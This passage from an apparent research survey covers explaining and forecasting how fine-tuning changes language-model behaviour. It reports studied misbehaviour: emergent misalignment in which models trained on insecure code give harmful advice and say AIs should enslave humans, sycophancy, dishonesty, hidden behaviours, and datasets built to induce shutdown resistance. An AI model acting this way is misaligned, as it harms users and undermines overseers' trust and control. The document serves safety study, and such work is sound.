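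The method returns a ranked list of examples with no written explanation. Xiao and Aranguri read the examples at the top and found harmful requests where the preferred reply complied and the rejected one refused. They then changed the data and repeated the preference training. The table gives the share of harmful replies after training, which was 7.63% with the original data.

| How they chose the examples | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 with the preference reversed |
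|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| By their score | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |
| By a gradient-based method | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| By a language model's toxicity ratings | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |

This tests the third criterion directly, because every retraining uses a different dataset. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring examples reduced harmful replies by 63%, while removing 30,000 random ones made little difference. Reversing the preferences in the highest-scoring examples reduced harmful replies by 78%, but doing the same to random examples reduced them by 35%, so choosing the right examples explains only part of the 78%.

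The rankings predict the direction of an effect better than its size. With the gradient-based ranking, the rate of harmful replies was nearly twice as high after removing 30,000 examples as after removing 12,000, although the ranking implied that the larger removal would help at least as much. Some of this difference may be chance, since the three random removals gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, which roughly indicates how much results vary between retraining runs. Xiao and Aranguri studied only one harmful behaviour in one family of models.

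### Explanations with a trigger

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, produce explanations that include a condition: when the model sees a certain trigger, it behaves in a certain way. Their tool, TURF, works on Tülu 3, an open model with public training data:

1. A language model lists ten attributes of every training prompt and ten of every response, and TURF groups similar prompt attributes together.
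2. Given an odd reply, TURF picks out what makes it odd, such as "provides extensive code examples".
3. It finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data.
4. It counts which prompt attributes occur most often with those responses. The attribute of the odd prompt that has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

For example, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal language. TURF found formal and elaborate vocabulary in 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

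A count like this shows only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues also changed the inputs. In one mathematics dataset, many prompts contained LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, and most responses used a software tool that Tülu 3 doesn't have when it answers users. If the model had linked the two, adding LaTeX to other mathematics questions should make it pretend to use the tool more often. When they added LaTeX, the model pretended to use the tool 50% more often, and its accuracy fell.

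In another test, they reformatted 1,500 reasoning questions to look like data-extraction tasks from the training set. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, barely changed, so the new format probably didn't simply make the questions harder.

Murray and colleagues tested one explanation by changing the training data. When asked what year Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 would deny that he had invented it. About 250 of its training examples reject false claims in the same form, such as James Watt inventing the airplane. Murray and colleagues trained new models with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accept true claims, and both changes reduced the false denials. Removing the larger dataset that the 250 came from, which teaches the model to push back against users, also reduced them. To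 predict the effect of the 250 examples, a person therefore needs to know what other data the model will train on.

These experiments show that an explanation of a finished run can support correct predictions about new inputs and new datasets. They are worked examples, so they don't show how often TURF's explanations would pass such tests. TURF also searches only supervised fine-tuning data, the sample replies the model learns from. Later reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken what the model learned from that data.

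### When there is no small set of examples to blame

In the flattery case, attribution would be accurate but not very helpful. All 1,000 conversations contain flattery, so all would rank highly, and the ranking would not show whether the model now flatters people about medicine.

Sycophancy from real training data may be even harder to trace. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing up to 60,000 examples chosen by probe-based attribution only weakly affected sycophancy, although the method worked well on other behaviours. If many examples each contribute a little to sycophancy, a short list of examples can't explain it.

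In reinforcement learning, an attribution method may also appear to succeed while detecting something other than the behaviour. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used bonus rewards to teach a small model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", so the answers that earned the bonus were known to be the cause. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the bonus-earning answers reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

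Standard attribution methods found these answers about four to five times as often as chance. But ranking the training steps by how strongly they pushed on the weights, without considering the behaviour, did as well or better in two of three training runs. The methods had mostly detected which steps changed the model. They were also inconsistent at picking out the right answers within a step. On one version of the model, the main method ranked an answer with the behaviour above one without it 62% of the time, but only 53% of the time on a fresh set of answers (chance is 50%).

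In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked to pretraining for causes of emergent misalignment. They found features that control it and matched them to web documents about villains and domination. Nautiyal points out that the match is a correlation and doesn't show that those documents created the features.

### Are planted changes too easy?

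In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) object that the adapter studies ask a model to name a behaviour that researchers chose and trained into it. In practice, the worrying change is often a side effect. A company might fine-tune a customer-support model on ordinary conversations and unintentionally weaken its refusals.

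A planted change is also more concentrated than most real ones. Xiao and Aranguri cite earlier work showing that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually strong traces in a model's activations, which make the change easier to detect. Results from introspection adapters also suggest that isolated changes are easier to detect. The adapter reported a hidden behaviour 22–26% of the time when the behaviour was the new change in a model, but only 8–10% of the time when it was already in the base model before the adapter's own training.

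Researchers usually defend testing on planted changes by saying that only these have known answers. Goel and colleagues built their models from labels for this reason, and Nautiyal argues that an attribution method can be tested only where there is a cause to find. Without a known answer, a judge can rate only how plausible an explanation sounds.

The reply is stronger for causes than for changes in behaviour, because researchers can measure changes in behaviour that nobody planted. Yoshida and colleagues collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had released, often for purposes unrelated to safety. They gave these models and their base models 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and scored how far each model complied. The difference between each fine-tuned model's scores and its base model's scores served as an answer key. They then trained adapters to report whether a model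 had become safer, riskier or neither in each category.

The table shows how often their best adapter was right about models it had not seen, compared with always giving the most common answer in the training data.

| Test | Always the most common answer | Best adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, familiar categories | 64.6% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, familiar categories | 53.7% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, new categories | 48.4% | 56.3% |
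| Gemma 3 12B, new categories | 51.0% | 51.9% |

The gains are modest, and the test set included only about a tenth of the 213 models. On average, a simple classifier based on the models' internal states did better than the adapter for familiar models and new categories. Yoshida and colleagues accept that the classification results alone don't establish a practical advantage for the adapter, although it can also produce a written report.

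This kind of answer key covers only behaviours that somebody thought to measure. Xiao and Aranguri retrained on changed data, which can test a claim about what caused an unplanted behaviour, but each test requires another training run.

Planted changes are still useful for ruling out methods. A method that can't find a concentrated, known change probably won't find a diffuse one. But success on planted changes is only weak evidence that a method will work on an ordinary run.

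### Nobody asked the readers

None of these studies measured people's predictions. Language models judged whether the adapters' descriptions matched the labels, and the attribution studies measured the behaviour of models. Two searches of arXiv found no study in which people read an explanation of a fine-tuning run and then predicted what the changed model would do, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest study found was Hong and Roth's experiment, in which participants read explanations of single answers.

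People may have particular trouble with attribution, because it gives them examples and leaves them to work out what the examples have in common. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) describes how this can go wrong. Someone who sees that a training picture of a tiger influenced how a classifier labeled another picture will guess which shared property mattered. If the classifier relied on a different one, its labels for further pictures will contradict her expectations.

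The same could happen to the manager. If the highest-ranked conversation is the one about opening a second restaurant on borrowed money, she might conclude that the model has learned to approve of debt. She might then predict that it will encourage a user to take out a large loan but warn the woman who has stopped taking her tablets.

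## Forecasting the behaviour that fine-tuning will produce

An explanation written after a fine-tuning run comes too late to prevent a faulty model. Before training, a forecaster uses the dataset and a description of the model to predict which behaviours the run will produce. In the flattery case, the manager would look at the 1,000 business conversations and estimate the probability that a model fine-tuned on them will congratulate the woman who has stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets.

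Companies already face this problem. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite business-skills data that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The data looked ordinary but made the model more dishonest, which was discovered only after release.

### The insecure-code experiment

Emergent misalignment is the best-known side effect of fine-tuning that researchers failed to foresee. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. On new coding requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time, as one would expect. But it also gave harmful advice and said that AIs should enslave humans, in reply to questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions,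 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Filan (2025), interviewing Owain Evans, one of the paper's authors, gives a figure of 6% for questions that the team had preregistered.

The team found the effect by accident. It had trained the model for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own habits. When the model gave itself a low score for alignment with human values, the team checked whether the score was accurate.

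Evans gave Filan an explanation that he called an intuition. Before fine-tuning, the model gives a low probability to secretly harming a user. Training has to raise that probability, and one way is to make the assistant's whole character more malicious. Nothing in the 6,000 examples penalises malice on other subjects, so the change spreads. Later datasets produced a stronger effect. Evans describes one in which sensible medical advice contains a single dangerous sentence, such as telling a patient who should see a doctor not to. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports misaligned answers 40% of the time with its new datasets, compared with 6% before.

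### What researchers expected

Before publishing, the team asked other researchers, who did not know the results, what they would have predicted. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary that collects reactions to the paper, reproduces Evans's description of the survey. The respondents read a long list that mixed the real experimental results with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. Overall, they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

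*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* calls this "a pre-registered survey of experts", who failed to predict the result. Evans called it "a little survey" in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. His descriptions show that people answered before they could have seen the results, but not that the team registered a plan for the analysis. He also gives no sample size or breakdown of the ratings, so readers cannot tell how many people were surprised or whether a few expected the result.

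Hiding the real results in a list was a good precaution, because asking directly whether insecure code would make a model praise Hitler would have revealed the result. But a rating of surprise isn't a probability, since one respondent might call a result highly surprising if she gave it a 10% chance, and another only if he gave it 1%. The team also already had a striking result when it ran the survey, so the answers are evidence that researchers missed this particular effect, but little evidence of how often they miss side effects in general.

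### Claims that the result was obvious

After publication, some people said they would have expected the result. One, quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, argued that the team had deliberately trained the model to undermine human interests in one area, so it was fairly straightforward that the misalignment would spread. Evans replied by citing the survey. Another commentator, Janus, asked why people who found the result obvious had never mentioned it beforehand.

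Some of the people who said they had predicted the result may have been right. Colin Fraser said that he had predicted it and was still surprised. According to the commentary, he predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would change others in unpredictable ways. That was correct, but it would also have been correct if the model's preferences had changed in some completely different way, so it deserves little credit as a forecast of this result.

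Anyone who thinks the generalisation was to be expected should also have expected what happened when the team changed the experiment. Betley and colleagues report these variations in their post and the discussion below it:

| Variation | Broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| The same requests, answered with secure code | None |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a legitimate reason | None in the main tests |
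| Only 500 different examples | Too few to produce it |
| Up to 256 insecure examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning | None |
| Number sequences with bad associations, such as 666 | Some, depending on the format of the question |
| Half secure and half insecure code | None, in one quick and informal trial |

Evans's account of a malicious character fits the first two rows well, but what it implies for the last row is less clear. The secure examples might keep the assistant's character from changing, or 3,000 malicious examples might still be enough to make it somewhat malicious. A person who knows the result can pick whichever version of the account agrees with it, perhaps without noticing.

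Some after-the-fact explanations make testable predictions. Fraser suggested that fine-tuning had taught GPT-4o to do the opposite of what it learned in safety training, and proposed repeating the experiment on a model with as little safety training as possible. In a later talk, also called *Emergent Misalignment*, the team reported that the effect appears in base models, which have had only pretraining. This counts against Fraser's explanation, or at least the version in which safety training is necessary for the effect.

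Fine-tuning on data with no malicious content can also lead a model to give misaligned answers, so a forecaster who had learned to look only for malice would miss the risk. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this kind of research, reports fine-tuning on two such datasets, one of aesthetic preferences and one of scatological preferences. Misaligned answers made up 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent answers, respectively, about the same as the 4.0% in an earlier study that used deliberately misaligned code.

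*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares how the base model internally represents different kinds of data, to test whether the generalisation is surprising given those representations. If the model already represents insecure code and hostile answers in similar ways, that would explain why training on insecure code also produces hostile answers, but it wouldn't show that anyone expected this to happen.

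Researchers need to record forecasts before the result is known, because afterwards someone who gave it a 5% chance and someone who gave it 70% can both claim to have expected it. They also need many forecasts, including plenty about runs where nothing goes wrong, to tell insight from pessimism. A pessimist who gives every alarming outcome a 70% chance will seem accurate on the insecure-code experiment but inaccurate on the control with secure code.

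### Five thousand forecasting questions

*Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026) provides such a collection. Chen and colleagues compiled over 5,000 questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy. The questions don't cover every combination because fine-tuning every model on every dataset would have cost too much.

Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 conversations that show one failure in one subject. In one of them, an assistant flatters people about business, which is almost exactly the invented case. GPT-4o wrote the replies, and GPT-5 checked both that the failure was there and that a safety reviewer would be unlikely to flag it. Another six contain correct answers to questions on subjects like astronomy and law. The remaining 16 start from real collections of training data, and most mix in flawed examples at rates of 10%, 25% or 50%.

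To find out what each run did, Chen and colleagues gave the model 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, before and after fine-tuning. One of the four answers to each question is misaligned. The model answers every question 20 times, and its score is the share of misaligned answers. A failure mode counts as having emerged if the increase passes two tests:

1. **It is consistent across questions.** A paired Wilcoxon test, which compares each question's score before and after, gives p < 0.05.
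2. **It is larger than the drift from harmless training.** The average increase must exceed a threshold, τ = μ + Kσ.

Here μ is the average change in the same model's score after fine-tuning on the six harmless datasets, and σ is the standard deviation of those changes. Chen and colleagues chose K separately for each model, so that on average at most 5% of harmless runs left out of the calculation would pass the threshold. Suppose harmless training raises a model's sycophancy score by 0.4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 2, which puts the threshold at 1 point. If the flattering conversations raise the score from 3% to 9%, the 6-point rise passes the threshold and sycophancy counts as having emerged.

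The second test matters because a model can change a little after any fine-tuning, and a forecaster shouldn't get credit for predicting that.

Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable models and nine of the datasets for the final test. All 426 test questions therefore concern a held-out model and a held-out dataset. The failure mode emerged in 95 of them (22%).

### How well the forecasters did

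The main measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher number to a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged than to a randomly chosen case where it didn't, with ties counting as half. If the forecasts were 0.6 and 0.3 for two failures that emerged, and 0.4 and 0.1 for two that did not, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. The real test has 95 × 331 = 31,445 pairs.

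The AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Dividing every forecast by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the forecasts useless as probabilities, so Chen and colleagues also report the Brier score (lower is better).

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Target model forecasting its own training | 0.448 | – |
| 17 frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48–0.65 | – |
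| Three frontier models, also shown how weaker models turned out | 0.72–0.76 | – |
| An open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| A small statistical model, given the same four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| The same forecast of 22% every time | 0.500 | 0.172 |

Frontier models were poor at forecasting the behaviour that fine-tuning would produce when they received only a description of the task and 100 of the training examples. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.653. When the test contained equal numbers of failures and non-failures, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. In a smaller trial, showing GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.6 up to 350 examples did not help.

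The last row of the table is a simple calculation, and it puts the Brier scores in perspective. Chen and colleagues compare their forecaster with one that always says 50%, which scores 0.25. But a forecaster who knew only that failures emerge about 22% of the time could say 22% every time and score

0.22 × (1 − 0.22)² + 0.78 × (0 − 0.22)² ≈ 0.172

The best forecaster scored 0.134, about 22% lower than that, which is a moderate improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol used the same signals and ranked the cases nearly as well, but its probabilities scored worse than the constant forecast.

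The AUROC is also less certain than it appears in the table. Chen and colleagues give a standard error of about 0.03, but this treats the 426 questions as independent, although the questions come from only 27 fine-tuning runs. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 200 other random choices of test models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

### The four signals

The winning forecaster starts from an AI agent's report on the dataset, which is at most 200 words long and based on 100 to 200 of the rows. A second model reads the report, along with some of the raw examples, and scores how coherently the data pushes towards a particular failure. The forecaster then combines four numbers:

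- **α**, how often this failure mode emerged in past runs;
- **γ**, the coherence score for this failure mode, averaged over five readings;
- **B**, the highest coherence score the dataset received for any failure mode;
- **b**, how often the model chose the misaligned answer before fine-tuning.

Each is measured in standard deviations from its average in past runs. The probability p is then:

z = −1.97 + 0.96α + 2.40B − 0.50γ − 0.19b

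p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If everything is average, the forecast is 12%. It rises to 48% if B and γ are both one standard deviation above average, and to 71% if the failure mode is also unusually common (α = 1).

Chen and colleagues attribute the minus sign before γ to the overlap between γ and B, which have a correlation of 0.97 because B is the largest γ. Without this explanation, the sign would seem to imply that pushing towards sycophancy makes sycophancy less likely. Leaving γ out makes no real difference to the results.

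The large weight on B shows that the forecaster relies mostly on how strongly the data pushes towards any misbehaviour, and much less on whether that misbehaviour matches the one in the question. This works because a dataset that produces one failure usually produces several. Across datasets, B had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much reading the data improves the forecasts. A forecaster that uses only α and b has an AUROC of 0.736, compared with about 0.80 for the full version. For questions about the same failure mode, reading the data raises the AUROC from 0.70 to about 0.80, so it helps to show which datasets are dangerous. For questions about the same dataset, the AUROC is 0.84 with or without it, so reading the data doesn't improve forecasts of which failures will emerge or in which models. Those distinctions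 come from past failure rates and the test of the model before training. Chen and colleagues concede that they have mostly built a way to estimate how hazardous a dataset is.

This is enough for a company choosing between two datasets. The manager in the flattery case needs a more detailed forecast, because she already knows that the data is bad and wants to know where the flattery will turn up.

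### What the outcomes leave out

A correct forecast that sycophancy will emerge wouldn't be enough to choose between explanations A and B either. The score is an average over 200 questions on many subjects, so it could rise because the model now flatters people much more about business or slightly more about everything.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds a similar problem with the single misalignment rate common in research on emergent misalignment. Models with similar overall rates can behave quite differently, and a low rate can hide a large change in one behaviour. The rate also depends on the judge, the test questions and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. Chen and colleagues' benchmark is more informative because it covers 16 failure modes separately, but the score for each is still an average.

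Excluding the harmless datasets, 15% of the failures that emerged after training were increases of less than one percentage point. The forecaster did about as well or slightly better without these cases, so they don't explain its success.

A more serious doubt is whether choosing a misaligned answer from a list of four predicts what a model will do in conversation. Chen and colleagues have only indirect evidence on this. They used their signals to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 real chatbot conversations, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rest. In an automated audit, another model talked to the fine-tuned model for up to 30 turns, and the fine-tuned model's behaviour was scored from 1 to 10 for how concerning it was. The average was 2.91 with the filtered data and 2.95 with the unfiltered data, a difference well within the margin of error. The original GPT-4.1 scored 2.82, so there was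 little harm for the filter to prevent, and the audit can't show whether the forecasts are accurate for open-ended conversation.

Even on the multiple-choice questions, removing the same number of examples at random worked better than the filter for GPT-4.1 but worse for two other models. A forecaster can correctly predict the effect of a whole dataset without knowing which examples cause it.

All of these results come from supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Companies often train on far more data and then use reinforcement learning, where the model's own answers become the training data and nobody can read them in advance. Forecasts can also fail because of small details, such as response length, that a report covering only the content of the examples would miss. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that an apparent cure for emergent misalignment, in which a few good examples seemed to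 remove it almost at once, depended in large part on response length. With lengths equalised and meaning preserved, the models again went back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour as the training data changed.

### Forecasting from the model's internals

Chen and colleagues' method needs only the dataset and the model's answers, so it works for models whose weights are secret. White-box methods also use the model's internal activity. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), as Chen and colleagues describe it, Wang and colleagues run the data through a model that hasn't been trained on it and average the resulting internal states. They then add this average to the model's internal states while it does a different task. If the model starts to misbehave, they forecast that training on the data would have a similar effect. The method doesn't change the weights, so it takes much less compute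 than a fine-tuning run.

Another approach uses calculus. A small training step changes the weights by about −η∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the new data and η is the step size. To a first approximation, any other quantity m that depends on the weights then changes by

Δm ≈ −η ∇m · ∇L

Both gradients can be computed from the model before training. If m measures the model's tendency towards a misaligned answer on some test prompt, the formula predicts whether training will strengthen or weaken that tendency.

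*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests a first-order forecast of this kind, made from frozen weights, against real runs. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the correlation between predicted and actual changes across test prompts was between 0.785 and 0.800. It was as strong after 20 training steps as after 375, which suggests that the original model largely determines where the effect will appear.

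But according to the paper, this correlation shows which test prompts will change, not which datasets will change them. A company choosing training data needs the second kind of forecast. The first kind might be more useful than anything in Chen and colleagues' benchmark for the manager, who has a dataset and wants to know whether medical questions are at risk. It would still give her only a list of numbers, and somebody would have to explain what the affected prompts have in common.

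### Training models to forecast

If models have privileged self-knowledge, it might help them forecast the results of their own training. When Chen and colleagues asked each test model to forecast itself, the AUROC was 0.448. That is about 1.5 standard errors below the chance level of 0.5, even treating the questions as independent, so it looks like guessing. However, the test models were weaker than the frontier forecasters and may just be bad at forecasting in general.

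Perhaps models need practice at predicting their own behaviour. Evans told Filan about an earlier study, *Looking Inward*, in which his team trained models to predict their own answers. A typical question asks whether the model would continue a random series of digits with an even or an odd number. Models were very bad at these questions before the training. The team compared each model with another model trained on the same information about the first, as Karvonen and colleagues later did with edited prompts. The team concluded that models can learn to introspect, whereas Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of privileged self-knowledge.

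Even a model that passes this test has predicted only the habits it already has. To forecast its own generalisation, it would have to predict how training on 1,000 new conversations will change those habits. The fine-tuned models that could report writing insecure code aren't evidence that models can do this, because they made their reports after the training.

Chen and colleagues trained an open model, Inkling, to forecast other models' runs. Training it on past outcomes raised its AUROC from 0.553 to 0.682. Training it on its own written reasoning, filtered to keep only the reasoning that led to good forecasts, gave an AUROC of 0.542. Inkling rarely predicted failures, so the filter kept an example for 87% of the non-failures but only 34% of the failures, which taught the model to predict even fewer of them. The low score therefore doesn't show that reasoning is useless.

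### People reading the data

Chen and colleagues did not give their test to people, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores. The nearest substitute comes from Ye and colleagues' collection of datasets with surprising side effects. Training on a dataset of about 150 conversations has to produce some behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, but the dataset must look like ordinary training data and give readers no reason to expect that behaviour.

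An automated search found these datasets. In one method, a language model writes descriptions of possible datasets, another step turns them into conversations, and a small model trains on the result. The next round uses slightly changed versions of the descriptions that worked best. The search used other models as stand-ins for human readers, and a final check used stronger models that the search had not used. The collection has 6,575 datasets covering eight behaviours.

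Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to predict the behaviour that 64 of the datasets would produce, on a test where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and a frontier model was right 86% of the time. The 64 datasets ranged from predictable to surprising, so the researchers' score isn't just due to choosing the hardest cases. But it doesn't estimate how well researchers would do on their own company's data, most of which nobody has searched for side effects.

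The model's 86% seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that frontier models did barely better than chance. The results probably differ because the studies asked different questions. Ye and colleagues asked about datasets already known to change behaviour, so a forecaster could succeed by noticing which behaviour suited the data. Chen and colleagues asked whether a particular failure would cross a threshold in a particular model, and the answer was usually no.

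These researchers read the training data without any explanation of it, so their 63% could serve as a baseline for measuring how much an explanation improves predictions. The model's result suggests that the data contained a good deal that people missed. If a model could describe the patterns it used, its explanation might raise people's score by as much as 23 points. But it might not be able to, since a model can recognise a pattern after training on a lot of similar text without being able to describe it.

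### What a dataset report would give a manager

Chen and colleagues publish one of their agent's reports, on the sycophantic business dataset. The agent estimates that 98–100% of replies validate whatever the user believes, 80–90% encourage gut feeling over evidence, and 60–70% approve of risky or ethically dubious tactics. It also reports that no special trigger switches the behaviour on, and its overall verdict is "highly misalignment-inducing".

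The manager would learn a lot about the data from this report. She still wouldn't know whether the flattery will spread to medicine, because the report fits both explanation A and explanation B. She would also have trouble turning "highly" into a probability. The statistical forecaster can do so because it was fitted to 2,336 past outcomes. GPT-5.6 Sol was not fitted to them, and it gave poor probabilities even when given all four signals. If people are similar, a report would help them see which of two datasets is riskier but not how worried to be about either. Printing the past failure rates beside the report might help and would be easy to try.

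The verdict also gives away the answer, so a test of what the manager has understood from the rest of the report would have to leave it out.

Chen and colleagues tested whether their forecasting signals, including a summary of the data, help a reader, but the reader was a language model and its task was to pick out bad training examples. Half of the 1,000 examples were harmless, a quarter were flattering business advice, and a quarter showed an assistant deliberately doing poor work on coding tasks. With the signals, the model caught 21% of the poor coding examples. Without them, it caught 2%, or 9% when the instructions used more neutral wording.

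A person might gain more from knowing the general pattern Chen and colleagues found than from reading a report on any one dataset. Data that pushes a model coherently towards one kind of misbehaviour tends to produce several kinds, including some that never appear in the data. A manager who knew this and had read only a few dozen of the flattering conversations would have good reason to ask the new model about blood-pressure tablets before releasing it.

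## Forecasting training curves and which method will win

A reader could forecast misbehaviour fairly well just by noticing that a dataset looked harmful. Researchers also forecast how a training run's loss or reward will change, and which of two methods will score higher on a benchmark. The manager couldn't use either forecast to predict what her model will say about blood-pressure tablets. But both depend on knowing how training works, and both can be checked against measured numbers, so nobody has to judge the right answer.

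### Reading the start of a run

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs from public logs: 150 each of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, plus 232 that 184 authors had uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The forecaster is given the first 20% of a run's curve, the run's settings, a description of the experiment and excerpts of the training code. The curve usually tracks the loss or, in reinforcement learning, the average reward. The forecaster predicts its value at eight later points, from 30% of the run to the end.

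A forecaster can't score well simply because a curve is flat, since Zhao and colleagues compare its error on each run with the error from repeating the last value it saw:

ρ = (forecaster's average error) / (average error from repeating the last value)

S = 1 − (geometric mean of ρ over runs)

The skill score S is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that does as well as repeating the last value, and negative for one that does worse.

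In one pretraining run, the loss fell from 11.21 to 6.79 during the visible part, then from 6.20 at the 30% mark to 5.14 at the end. Repeating 6.79 would have given an average error of 1.24. Claude Opus 5 had an average error of 0.045, so ρ was 0.036 and S was 0.96. Given only the curve, without the settings, description or code, it had an average error of 0.58 and S was 0.53.

The skill score S is one minus the geometric mean of the error ratios, so halving the error on one run cancels out doubling it on another. A score of 0.39 therefore doesn't mean that the forecaster removed 39% of the total error. Suppose repeating the last value is off by 0.20 on each of two runs, and a forecaster is off by 0.05 on one and 0.30 on the other. The ratios are 0.25 and 1.5, their geometric mean is √(0.25 × 1.5) ≈ 0.61, and S is 0.39, but the forecaster's total error is only 12.5% lower.

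Zhao and colleagues compared 11 language models with methods that only process numbers. The best of the number-only methods was LC-PFN, a small network that is trained on artificial learning curves and receives no description of the experiment.

| Runs | LC-PFN | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning (loss) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Reinforcement learning (mostly reward) | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
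| Hugging Face uploads | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The difference between 0.66 and 0.62 could be chance, because its 95% interval includes zero. Opus 5's lead on reinforcement learning is real. It beat LC-PFN by 0.29 on the runs both answered, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.41. All methods did much worse on the Hugging Face uploads, mostly because those logs are sparse and noisy.

Adding a run's settings, description and code to the curve sometimes made forecasts worse. Opus 5 had its best score on loss curves, 0.71, when it saw only the curve. The written material lowered its skill on fine-tuning runs by 0.19 but raised it on reinforcement learning from 0.33 to 0.43. It helped most on pretraining runs where the early curve is misleading. Runs often begin with warmup, in which developers start with very small training steps and gradually enlarge them, so slow early progress need not mean that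 the run has stalled. When warmup took up at least half of the visible part of the curve, the written material cut Opus 5's error by about a third.

Zhao and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the text from a different run in the same source. Its error hardly changed, with a ratio of 0.98 between the two errors (interval 0.83 to 1.16). The text seems to have helped mainly by identifying the kind of run. An AI-written explanation could improve a manager's predictions in the same way, because she learns from it that fine-tuning can cause flattery, even if every detail about her own run is wrong. Giving some readers the explanation of a different flattery run would show whether this is happening.

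No method reliably flagged failing runs in advance. The test used 100 runs that failed, for example because the reward collapsed, and 200 similar healthy ones. When a failure was 2% of the planned run away, the best language models rated the failing run as riskier than a healthy one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the failure was 10% away, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 61% and 67% of the time. In a more realistic test, a monitor checked each run at several points and was allowed false alarms on one in five healthy runs. The best language model caught 36% of the failures, and a simple statistical method caught 41%. A threshold on one logged quantity caught 51%, but the researchers had used that same quantity to label 38 of the failures.

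### Separating knowledge from extrapolation

LC-PFN's 0.62 shows that a forecaster can predict loss curves well with no concept of the learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step, so a good curve forecast is weak evidence of understanding. Zhao and colleagues designed two further tests that a forecaster can't pass just by extending the curve.

In the matching task, the model is given two complete curves from related runs and the two lists of settings, and must match each curve to its settings. The task requires no extrapolation, so a model can succeed only through knowledge of what the settings do. Five of the nine models tested were right 82–86% of the time, averaged over the three types of training. Three were at chance, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Yet Haiku scored 0.61 on forecasting loss curves, about the same as LC-PFN, so judging it by its forecasts would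 badly overestimate its knowledge of training.

Matching has its own weakness, because the models can already see the results. Zhao and colleagues therefore had the strongest models forecast each curve under each list of settings, using only the first 20% of the curve, and checked which assignment of settings to curves fitted better. GPT-5.6 Sol got 49% of the pairs right and Opus 5 got 47%, no better than guessing. They could recognise a setting's effect in a finished curve but couldn't use that knowledge to forecast one. People who find a training result obvious once they have seen it may also be unable to predict it.

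The early curve may have distracted the models from the settings. In an exploratory comparison on 256 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the direction of the difference 64% of the time with no curve and 50% of the time when given the first 20% of it.

For the other test, Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small language models themselves, in 36 pairs. The two runs in each pair differed only in whether they included a code change that froze the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token as it enters the model) from step 150 onwards. The models being tested had to predict which run would end with the lower loss. The visible part of each run ended before step 150, so the early curves showed no sign of the change.

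| Forecaster | Settings and early curve only | With a description of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the run that is currently ahead | 46% | – |
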